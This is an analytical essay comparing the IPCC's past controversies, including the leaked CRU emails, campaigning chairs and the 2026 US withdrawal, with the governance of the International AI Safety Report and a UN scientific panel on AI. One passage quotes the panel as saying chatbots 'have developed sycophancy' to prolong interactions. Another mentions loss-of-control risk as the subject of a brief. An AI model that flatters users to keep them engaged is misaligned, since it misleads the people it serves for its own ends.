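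Some of the emails were damaging. In 2004 Phil Jones, director of the Climatic Research Unit, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. In 2008 he asked a colleague to delete emails about the IPCC's work. The most quoted phrase, "hide the decline", was about a graph from 1999. Some tree-ring estimates of temperature fell after 1960 while thermometers showed warming. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings without making this clear on the graph.

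Three British inquiries reported in 2010.

| Inquiry | What it examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee | The unit's openness and the accuracy of its data | No reason to doubt the scientific consensus, but a culture of withholding information |
| Panel led by Ronald Oxburgh, a geologist | Eleven of the unit's papers | No deliberate malpractice, but too little help from professional statisticians |
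| Review led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant | The emails and the scientists' conduct | Honesty not in doubt and IPCC conclusions unaffected, but a lack of openness and a misleading 1999 graph |

Russell's team also checked the science without relying on the unit. It downloaded public weather-station data and produced a similar temperature record in under two days. The IPCC's 2007 report cited both of the papers Jones wanted to exclude. He could not control the chapter because it had many other authors and reviewers.

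The inquiries also had weaknesses. The university had commissioned both the Oxburgh panel and the Russell review, and the Oxburgh report was only about five pages long. The Commons committee later complained that the reviews had not fully investigated the request to delete emails. No inquiry could settle whether the scientists shared an outlook, though in one sense they plainly did, since they agreed about climate change, knew each other well and regarded some critics with contempt. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed, although none of this shows that they were wrong.

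The most persuasive answer came from an outside critic of the unit's work, the Berkeley physicist Richard Muller. He set up a project to rebuild the record of land temperatures from a larger set of stations. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded opponents of climate policy, provided part of the money. In 2011 Muller reported warming that closely matched the existing records. An AI panel could copy this approach by asking researchers who doubt the danger of losing control of AI to design and repeat the experiments that worry their colleagues most.

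### What the leak did to public trust

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010. Between the two surveys, the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell from 83% to 74%, and the share who thought the world was warming fell from 71% to 57%. Both falls are too large to be sampling error. The second survey ended more than two weeks before the IPCC's statement about Himalayan glaciers, so the later embarrassment over the glaciers can't explain much of either fall.

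The leak probably contributed, since trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views, who were the most likely to believe the worst of climate scientists. But the researchers also considered the recession, a cold winter and the change of president as possible causes. Even after this decline, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source the survey asked about.

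A BBC poll of 1,001 adults in Britain in February 2010, after both the emails and the glacier mistake had been in the news, found that 75% thought climate change was happening, down from 83% in November. Yet 73% of those who knew about the stories said the coverage had not changed their opinion of the risks. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, but William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith reported in 2014 that web searches for "climategate", the popular name for the affair, had halved about every six days, which is another sign that the effect was brief.

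A scientific body seems to lose some trust quickly after a scandal of this kind, mostly among people already inclined to distrust it. That loss can still matter a good deal to an international body if those people govern a large country.

### Leaders who campaign

The IPCC has had trouble with outspoken chairs under more than one American administration. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who became chair in 1997, spoke forcefully about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether Watson could be replaced. The next year the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

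Pachauri was more of a campaigner. He urged people to eat less meat, and in 2009 he personally endorsed a carbon dioxide limit of 350 parts per million, although the IPCC does not recommend targets. The InterAcademy Council warned in its 2010 review that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". In 2012 governments adopted a communications strategy under which IPCC representatives should keep to the content of its reports when speaking for the organisation, and make clear when they are giving personal opinions.

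The council's warning is sensible, but the experimental evidence is less alarming. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The post ranged from a plain research finding to a call for a particular policy. Only a call to build more nuclear power stations clearly reduced the scientist's credibility. Urging limits on emissions from coal plants did not. Taking sides between political parties is riskier. Floyd Zhang tested the effect of *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden on more than 4,000 participants. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and scientists in general slightly less. Neither experiment involved the chair of an official assessment, from whom people may expect more restraint.

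Yoshua Bengio has gone further in public advocacy than most IPCC chairs. He chairs the AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN AI Panel and is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

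Bengio believes he can keep these roles apart. At the launch of the UN panel's first report in July 2026, he said that policy recommendations would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to a UN transcript. He cited the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as a reason to separate scientific work from policy. When a journalist asked whether describing a danger was enough, Bengio answered that he and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, were active in policy discussions outside the panel. Ressa once interrupted an answer about what citizens should do and said she was not speaking as co-chair.

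The co-chairs did not always keep to that separation. The panel's website carried a personal message from them beside the report. As quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, they called AI "a weapon and a tool of domination" in the making and described the magnitude of the risks as "grossly underestimated". The panel as a whole had written, more cautiously, that concentrated capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture". It had not estimated how far people underestimate the risks, so the co-chairs went beyond its findings in a message that most readers would take as part of the launch.

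There is a good case for having such a chair. Nearly everyone who knows the subject well has an opinion about it, and readers can allow for published opinions. A chair who says nothing in public may have equally strong views. Bengio's scientific standing also helped to recruit authors and get ministers' attention. The AI Safety Report has described opposing opinions on loss of control fairly, and at the launch Bengio called himself "agnostic" about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

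On the other hand, a chair influences many small decisions that readers never see, such as which specialist to invite or which finding to put first. If new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than Bengio had thought, he would also have to contradict years of his own speeches to acknowledge it, and a sceptical government would doubt that he could.

The objection is stronger for the AI Safety Report, where Bengio has the final word, than for the UN panel, which has 40 members and a second co-chair. Asking him to stop speaking in public would remove a leading expert from the debate without changing his opinions. It would be better to give someone with different views the final decision on the sections about loss of control. The UN panel could also adopt the IPCC's rule on personal opinions and keep its co-chairs' personal messages off the page where it publishes its findings.

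### Whether the UN AI Panel favours catastrophic risk

In the three weeks after the UN panel published its preliminary report, critics accused it of several kinds of bias. Tucker and colleagues asked why the report emphasised frontier AI (the most capable systems) and catastrophic risk while covering the inequalities and harms of existing systems in less depth. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

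The text only partly supports this. Of the report's eight main findings, three are about frontier AI: how hard it is to test, how few companies can build it, and the growing use of agents (systems that act on their own). The other five are about uneven language coverage, countries' capacity to influence AI, the conditions under which it is useful, disinformation, and human rights. Outside the reference list, the word "catastrophic" appears only twice. By contrast, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted sections or text boxes to child safety, deepfakes in elections, and languages that AI serves badly, and discussed surveillance more briefly.

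Someone who followed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through the news would think it more preoccupied with catastrophe than someone who read its report. On its website, the panel says its "central warning" is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel then chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief.

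Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel dwelt on the failings of untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing law, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The panel did write that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question was how to apply them, but it barely examined any of them. It mentioned EU requirements to report serious incidents and did not discuss the Chinese rules. The critics were therefore right that governments learned little about which existing laws work.

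### A definition without makers

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) found bias in a single definition. He compared it with earlier official ones and argued that humans had gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Definition of an AI system | Where its objectives come from | Whether somebody designed it |
|---|---|---|
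| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes, "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes, "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN AI Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argued that this wording hides the people who build the systems, and that policies based on the report will do the same. He linked the wording to Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He added that such warnings are free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound powerful.

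Salvaggio is right about the definition, but much of the report contradicts the idea that the panel ignored AI's makers. The panel wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. Some passages do fit his complaint, such as the statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning excessive flattery, "to prolong interactions". This makes it sound as if the chatbots wanted longer conversations, when companies chose how to train them.

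Bengio's influence is a doubtful explanation. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, before the UN panel existed, when governments wanted to cover systems whose objectives nobody had written down. The practical danger also seems smaller than Salvaggio suggests. The EU's definition does not require a human to set the objectives either, yet the AI Act imposes detailed duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems, because it defines those companies separately. The panel could fix the problem by adding one sentence about who builds, trains and deploys the systems it describes.

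### Whether development goals came before science

Critics from opposite political sides have accused the panel of serving the UN's development agenda. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, raised the worry before the panel had any members. Its *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) asked whether the panel was meant to promote the best research on safe AI or to spread AI's benefits in line with UN development goals.

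Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher in Canada, criticized the panel from the left in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026). McNeil argued that the panel shared the UN's assumption that every country should adopt AI. Poor countries would need private investment to do so, which would make them more dependent on the few companies whose power the panel had warned about.

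AEI's fear that development aims would displace the science has not come true so far. The panel mentioned the UN's Sustainable Development Goals by name only once, and it did not treat adopting AI as good in itself. It reported that AI had almost no effect on Danish wages or employment, and that students in a Turkish experiment who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it. Some governments would welcome more attention to development. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, China urged them to make building countries' capacity a "core issue", according to Digital Watch.

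McNeil's point about assumptions is harder to dismiss. The panel assumed that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks of this scale. It suggested that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poor countries and called a UN platform for dialogue "one promising option". The wording is mild, but a UN body was commending UN projects without assessing the alternatives. The panel also did not consider whether a country might reasonably decide to adopt less AI. However, McNeil also faulted the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI, although its mandate forbids it to recommend them.

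The panel cannot satisfy all these critics, since some want less attention to frontier systems, some want less attention to development, and some want it to oppose the companies openly. Criticism from every side does not show that a report is balanced or correct, so the panel has to answer each criticism by pointing to what the report says.

### The departure of the United States

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and IPBES. The memorandum states only that membership is contrary to American interests. In a statement quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the administration said many of these bodies promoted "radical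 climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

The United States had already left the IPCC in practice when the order was issued. The panel has no formal exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating experts or paying contributions, and the United States had stopped doing all three in 2025.

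The American government has also distanced itself from both AI assessments. It had a nominee on the advisory panel for the first full AI Safety Report. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the government declined to back the final version. It gave no public reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the content or to international reports in general.

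In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the UN AI Panel's members by 117 votes to two, over American opposition. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel, however, has no power to regulate. The margin slightly overstates the panel's support, since two members abstained and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a position.

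| Body | What the US government did | What continued | What the body lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Stopped taking part in 2025 and ordered withdrawal in January 2026 | American scientists still write and review | Its largest funder and a well-staffed government reviewer |
| IPBES | Ordered withdrawal in January 2026 | American scientists can still contribute | A government's support and its review of drafts |
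| AI Safety Report | Commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, then declined to back it | Publication went ahead | The endorsement of the country with most of the leading developers |
| UN AI Panel | Voted against the members in February 2026 | Two American professors serve as members | The same country's political support |

The IPCC kept most of its access to American expertise. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* counted 55 authors from American institutions in the three main reports of the current assessment, about one in twelve. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel, which the government used to pay for. But NASA ended the contract for the mitigation working group's American support staff and abolished its own post of chief scientist, which the group's American co-chair, Kate Calvin, had held.

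Money is a larger problem. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, and gave nothing in 2025. Other countries filled a similar gap during Trump's first term, but this time the IPCC was already warning of an "accelerating decline" in contributions generally. The UN AI Panel receives no American government grant, but its staff must come from the existing resources of the UN, which depends heavily on American dues.

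Assessments can also lose data. The United States failed to report its greenhouse gas emissions to the UN in 2025. Carbon Brief quotes a Norwegian researcher who thinks outsiders can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from energy fairly closely, as long as the American government keeps publishing energy statistics. Emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate from outside.

The missing data would matter more for AI. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counted for 2025, and the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. American officials may learn things from testing these models that a hostile administration will not share, and an AI panel has few other ways to learn them.

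The effect on how governments use the findings is harder to measure. The United States will have no say in the wording of the next IPCC summaries, and its diplomats will be able to say they never approved them. Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies* quotes Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who regretted that the country could no longer help guide assessments that other governments rely on. Those governments still rely on them. The UN AI Panel presented its report in Geneva as planned, and countries that oppose the panel can still read it.

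### Whether any procedure could have kept an unwilling state

The United States turned away from four bodies that give governments very different amounts of control. At the IPCC and IPBES, it could have blocked any sentence in a summary. It could comment on the AI Safety Report but not veto it, and it had no role in drafting the UN panel's report. A veto was not enough to keep it in the IPCC, and neither was the 2002 election that replaced a chair it did not want.

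This record covers one country, mostly under one president, so it can't prove that procedure never matters. The January list did not include the ozone treaty, which may be because the treaty has a narrow purpose or because American chemical companies support it. Its legal form is a less likely reason, because the Senate had also ratified the UN climate convention, which was on the list.

Procedure probably matters more for governments that have doubts about a body than for those that object to its existence. Ukraine supported the UN AI Panel but abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving one member. A published rule for resolving such conflicts might have won its vote. The American complaint about opaque selection also deserved an answer, because some of the 72 countries that took no position may have shared it. Weakening the findings to win back American support would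 have been unwise, because Lovelace had objected to the UN's role before the panel had written anything.

An assessment body copes best with a state's departure when its experts do not depend on their governments to take part. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, the two American members of the UN AI Panel, serve in a personal capacity, so their government's vote against the appointments did not remove them. The IPCC achieved something similar, though less directly, by letting observer organisations nominate authors. If only governments could nominate, most American scientists would have been excluded at once.

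When a state leaves a body that works by consensus, it gives up its power to block decisions. Saudi Arabia, which stayed in the IPCC, has had far more influence on the current timetable than the absent United States. The remaining members can obstruct a body less easily if it decides by majority or leaves the text to its experts. It also helps if a state can return easily. The United States has left UNESCO and rejoined it more than once, and a future president could send a delegation to the IPCC without asking anyone to readmit the country.

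Funding needs more preparation, because other donors may take a year or two to replace a large contributor. A reserve covering a year's work would support the staff for some of that time. The loss of evidence from AI companies is the hardest to prepare for. The UN panel could ask developers for it directly, but they would have little reason to agree if their own government opposed the request. European regulators can demand technical documents from any company that sells general-purpose AI models in the EU. Confidentiality rules would prevent the regulators from sharing most of this material, but they could tell the panel whether a company's public claims matched its records.
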